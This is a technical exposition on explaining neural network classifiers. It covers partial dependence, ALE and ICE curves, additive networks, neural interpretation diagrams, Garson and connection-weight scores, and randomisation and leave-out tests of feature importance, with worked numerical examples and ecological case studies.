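An ALE curve may not describe any individual case. In the example network, the log-odds at x1 = −3 and x1 = 3 are equal for any fixed value of x2, so every ICE curve starts and ends at the same height. The ALE curve ends 2.80 lower than it starts because its first step comes from a case with low x2 and its last step from a case with high x2. The difference between its ends is therefore not the effect of changing x1 from −3 to 3.

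Apley discusses a similar example, f = x1·x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The ALE curve for x1 is ρ(x1² − 1), while the partial dependence curve is flat. He considers it unclear which is more meaningful, and calls the debate largely academic because analysts should not interpret single-feature curves alone when interactions are strong. He recommends also plotting the joint effect of the two features. This is sound advice, but an analyst cannot tell from a single ALE curve whether interactions are strong enough to require the joint plot.

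ALE has the same averaging problem. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the features are independent and the slopes of −5 and +5 cancel within every interval, so the ALE curve for X2 is also flat. *Null importance* (2026) points out more generally that a flat partial dependence or ALE curve can hide effects that offset one another.

Interval width is also a problem, because wide intervals move cases far from their real positions and bring back unrealistic inputs, while narrow ones contain few cases. *DALE* (2022) replaces the difference in output between an interval's two edges with the derivative at each case's actual position, which suits neural networks. In the example, this changes the steps from 1.29, 0 and −4.10 to 0.92, 0 and −4.72, which shows how rough an estimate from three intervals is. *RHALE* (2023) argues against equal-width intervals and lets the widths vary.

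Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, worked out how the random error in partial dependence and ALE curves depends on the number of cases, n. For partial dependence, the variance from using a limited sample shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For ALE with K equally filled intervals, it is closer to K/n, because each step uses only the cases in its own interval. Empty intervals add a systematic error.

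In one simulation with 1,250 cases, they deliberately overfitted a boosted-tree model and drew curves for a feature with interactions. The total variance of the ALE curve was 1.02 when they used all the cases both for training and for drawing the curve. It was 4.66 when they held back a fifth of the cases and drew the curve from those alone. For partial dependence, the total variances were only 0.09 and 0.11.

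Analysts have disagreed about whether to draw effect curves from training cases, which the model may have overfitted, or from held-out cases. Heiß and colleagues found that using training cases introduced negligible bias, and that the smaller sample left by holding cases out did more harm. For overfitted models, they got the best results by splitting the data into five parts, using each part to draw a curve for a model trained on the other four, and averaging the five curves. They tested spline models and boosted trees but no neural networks.

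### Which plot to trust

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, still presents ALE as the robust alternative when features are correlated. Simulations by Heiß and colleagues support this for some models. With two features correlated at 0.9 and well-tuned boosted trees, the mean squared error for the first feature was 0.281 for partial dependence and 0.016 for ALE, each measured against the curve the same method gives for the true function. For a spline model of a suitable form, the errors were 0.005 and 0.002. A model whose form matches the true function can extrapolate well, and unrealistic inputs then cause little error.

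In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) asked how much of a model one can rebuild from its curves. For each new case, they read the height of every centred curve at the case's feature values and added these heights to the model's average output. They scored the result by R², the share of the variation in the model's own predictions that it reproduces. They also proved that, if the features are independent, the partial dependence curves add up to the best additive approximation of the model, and whatever is missing is due to interactions.

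On 13 real datasets, with results averaged over four types of model including neural networks, R² was 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.71 for ALE, a difference well within chance. According to the standard advice, ALE should have done better, because features in real data are usually correlated. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE's difficulties with interactions cancel its advantage, but they did not test this. Their score also measures how well the curves add up to the model's predictions, which isn't quite the same as how correctly they show each feature's separate effect.

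In Selbæk and Hammer's artificial data, the accuracy of partial dependence curves depended heavily on the type of model. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, the curves reproduced 89% and 91% of the variation in two kinds of tree model, but only 54% for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because a tree model can only return values learned from the training cases, whereas a network is a smooth function whose output can become very high or low for inputs outside the data. They have not tested this explanation. Multiplying each of the network's curves by one fitted number raised the share to about 81%, so the error was apparently more in the curves' size than in their shape.

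The multiplication is also an easy check on the partial dependence curves. If it noticeably improves the fit on new cases, correlated features have probably distorted the curves, because with independent features it barely changed the neural network's score, however strong the interactions were. For a neural network with strongly correlated features, it seems sensible to draw ALE and ICE plots together, since ALE stays close to the data and the ICE curves show interactions that either average curve would hide.

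### Networks with exact curves

Another option is to build the network without interactions between features, so an average curve cannot hide any. An additive neural network is a GAM, as in the previous section, in which a separate small neural network computes each feature's curve (f1, f2 and so on). Rishabh Agarwal and co-workers introduced the best-known version, neural additive models, in 2020, and they train all the small networks together. The R package neuralGAM trains them separately, fitting each one to what the others leave unexplained and cycling through the features until the curves settle.

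Running values of x1 through its own small network gives the curve for x1. This requires no averaging over other features, so unrealistic combinations do not arise. On the log-odds scale, all the ICE curves for x1 are parallel, and partial dependence and ALE both give f1, the function that network computes, up to an additive constant.

Such a network, like any GAM of this kind, cannot represent interactions between features, so it could not reproduce the example network. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the data. In the comparison by Selbæk and Hammer, additive spline models fitted directly to the outcomes had an average AUC of 0.900 on the classification tasks, compared with 0.917 for the four types of unrestricted model and 0.883 for a plain linear model. For data like these, a user gives up fairly little accuracy in return for curves that describe the model completely. Adding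 terms for selected pairs of features, as Caruana and colleagues did in their pneumonia study, can recover some of the lost accuracy, but each pair then needs a surface instead of a curve.

Even exact curves can't show which of two correlated features matters. If x1 and x2 are equal in every training case, a network with f1 = 2·x1 and f2 = 0 makes the same predictions for those cases as one with f1 = 0 and f2 = 2·x2. The first network has a steep curve for x1 and a flat one for x2, and the second has the reverse. Both sets of curves are exact, and the training data give no reason to prefer either.

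## Reading influence from the connection weights

The curves in the last two sections come from feeding inputs to a network and recording its outputs. The weights and biases determine how the network maps inputs to outputs, so an analyst can also try to read each feature's influence directly from them, without any data. Ecologists have done this by drawing diagrams of the weights and by combining the weights into one score per feature.

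### Drawing the weights

Stacy and Uygar Özesmi introduced the neural interpretation diagram in 1999. It shows the features, hidden units and output as circles, and each connection weight as a line between two circles. In *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan explain that the thickness of a line shows the size of the weight relative to the others, and that black lines represent positive weights and grey lines negative ones.

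Leaving out the biases, the diagram of the example network has six lines:

| Line | Weight | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | Thin, black |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | Thinnest, black |
| x1 to h2 | 2 | Thin, black |
| x2 to h2 | −1 | Thinnest, grey |
| h1 to output | 6 | Thick, black |
| h2 to output | −6 | Thick, grey |

A reader can find the direction of an effect by following a path from the feature to the output. Increasing the feature raises the output through that path if its two lines have the same shade, and lowers it if they differ. Here x1 raises the output through h1 and lowers it through h2, while x2 raises it through both.

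The shade of a single line means little on its own. Replacing h2 with its mirror image, as in the first section, reverses the shade of all three lines at h2 but changes neither the predictions nor the direction of any path.

If all of a feature's paths raise the output, as they do for x2, every term in the slope formula is positive, so increasing that feature can never lower the output. When the paths conflict, as they do for x1, the diagram doesn't show which of them is stronger at a given input, so an effect curve is worth drawing.

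### Reading interactions from the diagram

In a network with one hidden layer, features can interact only if they feed into the same hidden unit, so ecologists read the diagram one hidden unit at a time. Özesmi, Tan and colleagues did this in *Generalizability of Artificial Neural Network Models in Ecological Applications* for a network with four hidden units that predicted whether a red-winged blackbird nest would produce any fledglings. Its five features were vegetation durability, nest height, water depth, distance to open water, and distance to the marsh edge.

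They interpreted one hidden unit as showing that success was higher in flimsy vegetation if the nest was high and the water deep, and another as showing that success was higher in durable vegetation far from open water. These two rules may explain why their effect curve for durability had shown high success at both ends of the scale and low success in the middle.

A hidden unit only adds up its weighted inputs, so such rules are not strict logical conditions. The first rule, for example, doesn't strictly require both a high nest and deep water, because very deep water could make up for a low nest. The network also predicted no better than guessing at another marsh, where its AUC was 0.47 in one year and 0.53 in another, compared with 0.75 on the marsh that supplied the training data. The diagram is therefore weak evidence about blackbirds in general, whatever it shows about this network.

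Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, give a simpler rule, under which two features interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. By this rule, x1 and x2 interact in h2 but not in h1, yet h1 produces an interaction by itself. In a network with z = 6·h1 − 3, raising x1 from −1 to 0 adds 1.33 to the log-odds when x2 is 0, but only 0.09 when x2 is 3, because h1 is then already almost fully on. The rule also depends on how the analyst codes the features. If the dataset records x2 with its sign reversed, the opposite signs move from h2 to h1 while the predictions stay the same.

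A more reliable check is to train a second network in which each feature has one hidden unit of its own. Özesmi and colleagues recommend this "transformation-only" network. Like a GAM, it cannot represent interactions, so if it predicts as well as the full network, the interactions in the full network's diagram contribute little to accuracy.

### Too many lines

A network with n features, m hidden units and one output has m·(n + 1) lines. The blackbird network had 24 lines, and a version with 20 hidden units had 120. The larger network fitted the training data slightly better, with an AUC of 0.79. Özesmi and colleagues chose the smaller one, partly because its effect curves agreed better with what they knew about blackbirds. That was a reasonable choice, but it makes the plausibility of the results weaker evidence that the network had learned something real.

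Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan consider diagrams with 20 or more features too complicated to give any insight. The cancer networks of Plate and colleagues had 19 features and up to four hidden units. A diagram of one such network has up to 80 lines, and a committee needs eighteen diagrams. Olden and Jackson's randomisation test can simplify a diagram by removing connections that chance could explain.

Most ecologists now draw the diagrams with software. Beck's *NeuralNetTools* describes a package for the programming language R that draws them, calculates the two scores explained below, and produces Lek's profiles. The package's line widths run from 1 to 7 by default, so a weight a hundred times larger than another gets a line at most seven times as thick. This makes small weights look more important than they are.

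### The Garson score

In 1991, G. David Garson proposed a way to turn the weights into one percentage per feature. With w_ij as the weight from feature i to hidden unit j, and v_j as the weight from that hidden unit to the output, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each path, multiply the two weights and drop the sign: |w_ij·v_j|.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each feature's product by the total for all features.
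3. Add up each feature's shares over the hidden units, and divide by the number of hidden units, m.

As a formula,

Garson score of feature i = (1/m) · Σ_j ( |w_ij·v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj·v_j| ),

where k runs over all the features. For the example network:

| | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products at h1 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 18 |
| Shares at h1 | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Products at h2, without sign | 2 × 6 = 12 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 18 |
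| Shares at h2 | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Garson score | 67% | 33% | 100% |

Moving x1 from −5 to 0 with x2 at 0 raises the log-odds by 5.43, and moving x2 from −3 to 3 with x1 at 0 raises them by 5.97. The effect curves therefore don't support the score, which rates x1 as twice as influential as x2. The two-to-one ratio comes from the weights into the hidden units, which determine how quickly a hidden unit switches on as the feature changes, not how much the output changes as a result.

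The weights from the hidden units to the output don't affect the Garson score, because v_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator of step 2 and cancels. Every hidden unit therefore counts equally. Adding a third hidden unit, S(2·x2), with an output weight of 0.001 to the example network could change the log-odds by at most 0.001. But it would change the Garson scores to 44% for x1 and 56% for x2, reversing their ranking. Multiplying each hidden unit's shares by |v_j| before adding them would fix this.

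Kingston and colleagues criticise the score for dropping the signs. If a feature raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the opposing effects should reduce its importance, but the score adds their sizes. If h2 were an exact copy of h1 and the output weights were still 6 and −6, the two hidden units would cancel completely. The log-odds would then be −3 for every input and neither feature would matter, but the Garson scores would still be 67% and 33%.

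Özesmi and colleagues use another unsigned measure, the relevance, which is a feature's share of the squared weights. For the weights into the hidden layer of the example network, the relevance of x1 is 8/10, or 80%, and that of x2 is 20%. Squaring makes the larger weight count for more.

Researchers still use the Garson score. *Interpretable Artificial Neural Network Models for Predicting Anti-Adalimumab Immune Complex* (2025) applied it to a classifier for patients with Crohn's disease, and *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)* (2025) to a network with five genes as features. But formulas called "Garson" may not all be the same calculation. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (2026) prints one that sums over the features and omits the weights to the output. As printed, it would give one number per hidden unit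 instead of one per feature.

### The connection-weight score

Olden and Jackson kept the signs. Their connection-weight score multiplies the two weights on each path and adds up the products:

connection-weight score of feature i = Σ_j w_ij·v_j.

For the example network,

x1: 2·6 + 2·(−6) = 12 − 12 = 0

x2: 1·6 + (−1)·(−6) = 6 + 6 = 12.

This score also accounts for the output weights. It is correctly 0 for both features in the network with two identical hidden units. Adding the hidden unit with an output weight of 0.001 changes x2's score only from 12 to 12.002. Olden and colleagues later compared the score with Garson's method and others on simulated data.

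But in the example network, a score of 0 for x1 is badly wrong. With x2 at 0, x1 can move the probability from 0.05 to 0.92. The slope formula from the first section explains the error. It adds up the same products, but first multiplies each by h_j·(1 − h_j), which depends on how far the hidden unit is switched on. For x1, with x2 at 0, the two paths contribute as follows:

| x1 | Path through h1 | Path through h2 | Slope |
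|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12 × 0.197 = 2.36 | −12 × 0.007 = −0.08 | 2.28 |
| 0 | 12 × 0.045 = 0.54 | −12 × 0.045 = −0.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 × 0.007 = 0.08 | −12 × 0.197 = −2.36 | −2.28 |

At x1 = −1, almost all of the slope comes from h1, and at x1 = 1, almost all of it comes from h2. The two contributions cancel exactly only at x1 = 0. The score adds +12 and −12 as if both paths were always equally active.

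The score of zero does match one property of the network, since the log-odds are the same when x1 is very low as when it is very high. But this match is a coincidence, because if the weight from x1 to h2 were 3 instead of 2, the log-odds would still be −3 at both extremes, while the score would be 12 − 18 = −6.

An analyst can avoid this error by looking at the products before adding them. The products for x2 are both +6, so its effect always has the same direction. The products for x1 are +12 and −12. Opposite signs like these are a reason to draw the effect curve before concluding that the feature doesn't matter.

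### When the signed sum is exact

If the hidden units are linear, meaning that each passes on its weighted sum without applying a curve, then h_j = a_j + Σ_i w_ij·x_i, and the log-odds are

z = c + Σ_j v_j·a_j + Σ_i (Σ_j w_ij·v_j)·x_i.

The expression in brackets, the connection-weight score, is the coefficient of feature i and has the same meaning as a coefficient in logistic regression. If the example network were linear, it would be z = 33 + 12·x2, and x1 really would have no effect.

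Logistic hidden units are nearly linear when their inputs are close to zero, where S(u) is about 0.5 + u/4, so the slopes there are about a quarter of the scores. In the example network, they are exactly a quarter of the scores at x1 = 0, x2 = −3, where both hidden units output 0.5 and the slopes are 0 and 3. Small weights and biases tend to keep the hidden units' inputs close to zero, so the score should work better for networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

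Kingston and colleagues tested the score on an artificial time series in which each value depends linearly on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise. The true coefficients were 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5. A network with only these three inputs and no hidden units had scores of 0.32, −0.68 and −0.56. They then trained a network with two hidden units on the previous 15 values. Its scores for the three real influences were 0.87, −1.34 and −0.99. But by far the largest scores, 3.50 and 3.53, were for the values 12 and 13 steps earlier, which the formula for the series didn't use.

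The scores probably exaggerated the influence of two irrelevant inputs on the larger network, because they are exact only for linear hidden units. Kingston and colleagues concluded that this network had learned the wrong relationship, but its typical error was almost the same as the smaller network's (0.542 against 0.544), and the outputs of the two networks nearly coincided in a plot. If the irrelevant inputs had dominated the larger network, its outputs should have looked quite different.

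### When the scores mislead

Some changes to the example network leave its predictions the same, or almost the same, but change the scores. Setting the biases to zero does the opposite:

| Change to the example network | Effect on predictions | Garson scores, x1 and x2 | Connection-weight scores, x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 67%, 33% | 0, 12 |
| Record x2 in months instead of years | None | 96%, 4% | 0, 1 |
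| Add 6·S(2·x1 + 20) − 6 to the log-odds | Under 0.0003 on the log-odds, for x1 from −5 to 5 | 78%, 22% | 12, 12 |
| Set the biases of both hidden units to 0 | x1 has no effect when x2 is 0 | 67%, 33% | 0, 12 |

Recording x2 in months instead of years divides its weights by 12, as it would a regression coefficient, so both scores fall even though x2 matters as much as before. The usual remedy is to standardise the features before training, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Özesmi and colleagues recommend this because it consistently improved their models, but it also makes the weights comparable. For a network already trained on the original scales, multiplying each input weight by its feature's standard deviation has the same effect on the scores.

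In the third row, the added hidden unit is saturated. Its output is almost exactly 1 over the whole range of the data, so it acts as a constant. Its weights still count in full, and they raise x1's connection-weight score from 0 to 12. Standardising doesn't help here, because the weights alone don't show which values of the features occur in the data.

The last row shows that the scores ignore the biases. With x2 at 0, x1 has a large effect in the original network and none in the changed one, but each score is the same for both networks. An analyst who has the data can avoid both faults by applying the slope formula to every case, because the formula includes the biases and gives saturated hidden units almost no weight. The slopes need no more information than an effect curve, so the scores' main advantage is that they are quick and don't require the data.

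### Several hidden layers

In a network with more hidden layers, each path from a feature to the output passes through one hidden unit in each layer. The connection-weight score is then the product of the weights along each path, added up over all the paths. The score is again exact if all the hidden units are linear.

The manual for Beck's package, *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*, lists weights for a small network with two features and two hidden layers of two units each. The first feature has four paths to the output, with products of −0.155, 1.074, −0.012 and −0.139, so its score is 0.77. The second feature's score is −0.03. If the hidden units are logistic, the output's actual slopes with respect to the two features are about 0.025 and −0.003 when both features are 0. The scores have the correct signs and ranking, but the first feature's score is 28 times the size of the second's, while its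 effect is only about nine times as large. The scores differ from the slopes because they leave out the logistic curves of the two hidden units on each path.

The number of paths grows quickly as hidden layers are added. Another example in the manual has hidden layers of 5, 7 and 6 units, which give every feature 210 paths. If the products of the weights along these paths have mixed signs, a score near zero could mean either that the feature has little effect or that large effects cancel in the sum but not in the network.

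The package's function for the Garson score accepts only networks with one hidden layer and one output. The function for connection-weight scores, called olden, accepts multiple hidden layers and outputs. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* advises users to interpret only the relative size and sign of the scores within one network, and not to compare scores between models. Networks with practically the same predictions can have different scores, as when the saturated hidden unit raised x1's score from 0 to 12.

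Some networks have skip layers, which connect the features directly to the output. The olden function adds these direct weights to the score. This is correct for linear hidden units, since a direct weight is one more part of the coefficient. But paths through logistic hidden units near the middle of their range have only about a quarter of their nominal effect, so the sum understates the direct connections. The documentation says that the original method did not cover networks with skip layers, and it advises caution. The Garson function ignores the direct weights, which can be worse if most of a feature's influence passes through them.

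### A comparison with partial least squares

*Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) compared both scores with those from partial least squares (PLS), an established linear method. Researchers in metabolomics, the paper's field, mostly use PLS to classify samples such as blood or urine by the many small molecules (metabolites) measured in them. PLS combines the metabolites into a few weighted sums, called latent variables, and predicts the class from those.

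PLS has the same layout as a network with one linear hidden layer, with latent variables in place of hidden units, though it finds its weights differently. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives one coefficient per metabolite, by the same formula as the connection-weight score. PLS users also calculate VIP, an unsigned measure of importance, from squared weights. Mendez and colleagues treated the Garson score as the counterpart of VIP.

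Their main dataset had urine measurements from 43 people with gastric cancer and 40 healthy people. Of 149 metabolites, 52 passed the quality checks. They took logarithms of the measurements and standardised them, which removes the effect of differing units. They used cross-validation to choose two latent variables for PLS and two logistic hidden units for the network, then refitted each model on 100 random resamples to get a 95% confidence interval for every score. They checked the results on a second dataset by classifying 485 men and 483 women by sex from 189 metabolites in blood plasma.

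In the cancer data, the connection-weight scores correlated with the PLS coefficients at r = 0.85, and the Garson scores with VIP at r = 0.75. The PLS coefficients differed significantly from zero for 23 metabolites and the connection-weight scores for 25, with 17 metabolites on both lists. Two random lists of these lengths would share about 11, so the overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than the count of 17 suggests. For the unsigned measures, with confidence intervals taken into account, 7 metabolites were important by VIP and 8 by Garson. Six were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

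Mendez and colleagues nevertheless recommend the connection-weight score. It can be positive or negative, so an analyst can test whether its confidence interval includes zero. A Garson score is never negative, so it needs a different threshold for importance. They used the average score, a choice they acknowledge has no statistical justification.

Mendez and colleagues call the agreement surprising and take it as a sign that both scores are valid. It is less surprising because the two models performed almost equally well on the test samples, with an AUC of 0.90 for the network and 0.89 for PLS. The network had evidently found little useful curvature or interaction, and the connection-weight score of a nearly linear network should match a linear coefficient. Mendez and colleagues say that the network's advantage for strongly non-linear relationships remains to be proven, and the same is true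 of the scores. No one knows which metabolites really distinguish the patients, so both methods could be wrong even though they agree.

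## Testing whether an influence could be chance

Even a network trained on random numbers has connection weights. Before explaining why a feature has a large score, an analyst needs to know how large a score the same training procedure would give it by chance. Olden and Jackson proposed a randomisation test for this in 2002.

### Why a large weight proves little

Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them step by step, so the final weights depend partly on the starting ones. Two runs on the same data could produce the example network with its two hidden units in opposite order. The predictions would be identical, but the path from x1 through the first hidden unit would have a product of +12 in one network and −12 in the other. The connection-weight score adds up the products of all the paths from x1, so it would be the same for both. Other differences between runs, such as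 the saturated hidden unit in the previous section, do change the score.

Özesmi and colleagues train every version of a network from at least five random starts and average the results, because they found that a new start changes accuracy about as much as new training settings do. The differences between starts can be small. For a network with four hidden units, *Generalizability of Artificial Neural Network Models in Ecological Applications* reports an average AUC of 0.77 over ten starts, with a standard deviation of 0.01. But networks that predict equally well may have different weights, so stable accuracy does not show that the influence scores are stable.

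A flexible network also fits noise. Özesmi and colleagues used 150 random resamples of the training data to correct one model's AUC for overfitting. The corrected AUC was 0.663, but the AUC on independent data was only 0.511. An analyst could have drawn a diagram of this network and ranked its features as easily as for a network that predicted well.

### Olden and Jackson's test

In *Illuminating the "black box"* (2002), Olden and Jackson compare a network's weights with those of networks trained on shuffled outcomes. The test has six steps:

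1. Train several networks on the real data from different random starting weights. Keep the one that predicts best, and note its starting weights.
2. Record the product of the two weights on every path from a feature to the output, and each feature's connection-weight score.
3. Shuffle the response among the cases, so that each case keeps its own features but receives a randomly chosen outcome from the dataset.
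4. Train a network on the shuffled data from the same starting weights, and record the same products and scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 999.
6. For each product or score, count the shuffled values that are at least as extreme as the real one. Add one to this count, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one.

Suppose that the score for temperature is 4.1, and that 12 of the 999 shuffled networks give temperature a score at least that far from zero. Then

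p = (12 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 13/1000 = 0.013.

The extra one stands for the real data. If the outcomes had nothing to do with the features, their real order would be one of 1,000 equally likely orders, and it would be among the 13 most extreme 1.3% of the time. With 999 shuffles, p can never be below 0.001. This p is also an estimate, so a second set of 999 shuffles could easily give 0.009 or 0.017.

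Reusing the starting weights removes one source of variation, since any difference between the networks then comes from the outcomes. But the comparison slightly favors the real data, because the analyst picks starting weights that suit it. A stricter version would try several starts for every shuffle and keep the best, which with ten starts means training about 10,000 networks.

An analyst who uses p-values to decide which paths to remove from a neural interpretation diagram should then check the pruned network's predictions, because paths that seem dispensable individually may matter together.

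### Fish in Ontario lakes

Olden and Jackson's own example predicted a quantity rather than a class: the number of fish species in a lake, based on its habitat. Olden later helped to apply the test to a classifier. Vander Zanden, Olden and colleagues (2004) used this classifier in *Predicting Occurrences and Impacts of Smallmouth Bass Introductions in North Temperate Lakes* to find lakes that smallmouth bass might invade. Anglers had been spreading the bass northwards, and bass eat the small fish that lake trout need.

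The classifier had 20 features, covering each lake's glacial history, climate, size, water chemistry and other fish. Vander Zanden and colleagues standardised the features and tried networks with 1 to 25 hidden units. The network with five hidden units predicted best. They trained it on 2,615 lakes and, using cross-validation, correctly predicted the presence or absence of bass in 90% of them. It was correct for 77% of another 431 lakes. Always answering "absent" would have been right for 72% of the first set of lakes and 64% of the second.

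Only mean annual temperature, lake area and the number of fish-eating species were significant in the randomisation test. All three raised the predicted probability of bass. Vander Zanden and colleagues also describe bass lakes as having long shorelines and high rainfall, but the scores for those features were within the range that chance could produce.

Temperature is a plausible influence on a warm-water fish at the northern edge of its range. The number of fish-eating species is harder to interpret. Smallmouth bass eat fish themselves, so unless the count left them out, this feature included some of what the network was predicting. A randomisation test cannot detect this mistake, because the link between the feature and the response is real.

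### Many tests and many networks

With 20 features and a 5% threshold, one feature should appear significant on average even if none is related to the response. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be 64%. The bass network also has 100 paths from a feature to the output, so about five should appear significant by chance.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 features, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and an analyst needs at least 399 shuffles to get a p-value that low. For 100 paths, it becomes 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 shuffles. A less wasteful correction ignores the scores' signs, records the largest feature score in each shuffled network, and compares every real score with those maxima. This needs no extra training, but the features must be on a common scale.

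How much computation retraining takes depends on the model. A modern computer can easily train a thousand small networks, but repeating the whole 1996 cancer study for 999 shuffles would have meant training about a million networks.

### What the null hypothesis says

*Randomization analyses in niche and distribution modeling* suggests three questions for any randomisation test: what changes in each replicate, what stays constant, and what the analyst measures. In Olden and Jackson's test, the order of the outcomes changes, the features and the correlations between them stay constant, and the analyst measures weights.

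Shuffling the outcomes breaks their link with every feature at once. The null hypothesis is therefore that no feature, alone or in combination, has anything to do with the response, which is sensible for testing a whole model. *Modeling regulatory cascades using Artificial Neural Networks* describes such a test for networks that predict the activity of yeast genes. Each target gene's values were shuffled in 100 trials, and the best network trained on the real values always predicted better than any trained on shuffled values.

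The bass network would easily pass such a test, since bass obviously prefer some lakes to others. But an ecologist who tests the score for rainfall wants to know whether rainfall matters when temperature and the other features are in the model. Shuffled networks don't reproduce that situation, because temperature has no effect in them either.

A network without hidden units (a logistic regression) shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half the cases belong to the class, that strong features put every case's probability of belonging at either 0.05 or 0.95, and that one further feature is pure noise. The noise feature's estimated coefficient varies more from sample to sample when each case provides less information, and that information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the case's probability. This product is 0.0475 in the real data but about 0.25 in the shuffled data, where nothing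 predicts the outcomes and every p is close to 0.5. In large samples, the coefficient therefore varies √(0.25/0.0475) ≈ 2.3 times as widely in the real data as in the shuffled data, and about 39% of such noise features would pass a test that should pass only 5%.

If the response is a quantity, as in Olden and Jackson's example, the error goes the other way. In a linear regression, a coefficient's spread is proportional to the spread of what the model leaves unexplained. If the other features explain 75% of the variance, the unexplained part has half the standard deviation of the response, but after shuffling the model explains almost nothing. The shuffled coefficients vary twice as widely as they should, which doubles the size a real effect needs to count as significant.

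With hidden units, the error also depends on how training limits the weights, and it has no simple formula. For a classifier that predicts well, a p-value of 0.04 from this test is weak evidence about any single feature. A feature with no effect of its own can also get a low p-value because it is correlated with one that matters and both have weight in the network.

### Comparing chosen features with random ones

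Another way to check influence scores is to see whether the features they pick out are useful. Watts and Worner did this in *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology* (2006) for classifiers that predict whether an insect pest has established itself in a region. Their data covered 135 climate features for 459 regions and four species: two aphids, a grain weevil and a fruit fly.

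For each species, they trained networks on 1,000 random selections of the data, calculated each feature's contribution by Olden and Jackson's method, and ranked the features by their average contribution. They then took features from the top of the ranking until these made up 10% of the total contribution, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. For the cabbage aphid, the sets had between 5 and 92 features. They trained new networks on each set and compared them with networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen features.

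The chosen features did significantly better in all 36 comparisons. Watts and Worner conclude that the method is generally sound and that we can have some confidence that the features it identifies are significant.

The result supports the ranking as a whole, but it is weak evidence about individual features. A set of five can beat a random set even if two of its members are useless. The accuracies were also measured on the training data, which Watts and Worner chose deliberately because they wanted to know how the features affect a network's learning. But the scores came from networks trained on the same regions, so features that had helped those networks fit noise could help the new ones fit it too. A comparison on the fifth of the regions they had kept for validation would have been more convincing.

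### Randomising one feature at a time

In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) randomise the inputs one after another and measure how much each contributes to the network's predictive ability. *Harnessing deep learning to forecast local microclimate using global climate data* describes a similar procedure that replaces one feature in the test data with random values. Repeating this several times gives an average loss of accuracy and a standard deviation for each feature.

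This black-box method needs no retraining, and it can find an influence that the connection-weight score misses. Suppose the example network has three test cases, all with x2 = 0. The case at x1 = 0 belongs to the class, and the cases at x1 = −5 and x1 = 5 do not. The network predicts all three well, with a total deviance of 0.36. Swapping x1 between the case at 0 and either of the others raises the deviance to 11.2, although the connection-weight score for x1 is zero.

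Kemp and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they knew how the inputs affected the output. Some relationships were linear, some were nonlinear, and some involved correlated inputs. The method ranked the inputs correctly by importance every time, and did as well as or better than connection weights. Its success with correlated inputs is encouraging, because randomising one input when inputs are correlated creates the same unrealistic combinations that distort partial dependence plots. However, ranking inputs correctly is easier than estimating how much each one matters.

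The result also depends on how the random values are chosen. The microclimate procedure draws them between the feature's minimum and maximum. In the bass data, lake area runs from 1 to 29,484 hectares, but three quarters of the lakes cover 107 hectares or less. If the draws are spread evenly over the range, more than 99% of the random lakes will be larger than 107 hectares. Shuffling the feature's own values among the test cases avoids this problem.

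The standard deviation over repeated randomisations shows how much the result depends on the random values, for one trained network and one set of test cases. It does not measure the feature's significance in general, because another network trained on the same data might rely on a different feature.

### Leaving a feature out

Recent tests mostly define importance by what a model loses without the feature. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, adopt a general definition from earlier work by Williamson and co-workers:

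importance of feature i = V(best model with all features) − V(best model without feature i).

V measures how well a model predicts in the whole population. For a classifier with two classes, Singh and colleagues use the average log-likelihood as V, so a feature's importance is half the increase in average deviance when that feature is left out. The null hypothesis is that leaving the feature out does not reduce V. The test therefore shows whether a feature improves predictions given the others, which is what the ecologist asking about rainfall wants to know.

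If two features carry the same information, however, a model can do without either one, so both have an importance of zero. Lake area and shoreline length overlap, so such a test might find that neither matters much even if lake size matters a great deal. An analyst can avoid this by leaving out both features together, which the definition allows.

In its plain form, the test requires training a second network for every feature or group of features. Singh and colleagues avoid full retraining by assuming that the network without the feature differs from the original only by a small adjustment to the weights. They find this adjustment with a penalised logistic regression, which they report is faster than retraining. They note that most earlier tests of this sort were for predicting quantities, not classes.

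*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) returns to testing the weights, in a deep network that first combines the features into a few weighted sums. The test divides a feature's estimated weights in those sums by their statistical uncertainty, squares and adds the results, and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution to get a p-value. It needs no shuffling, but it relies on large-sample theory and requires a network with that layout.

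Researchers who retrain a model repeatedly have to decide what the repetitions represent. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) excluded each feature in turn and retrained a model for brain recordings nine times, each from a different random start. If a feature made no difference, each of the nine changes in accuracy would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. All nine changes go in the same direction in only two of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/512, or about 0.004. The paper advises reading this value only as a sign that all the starts agreed.

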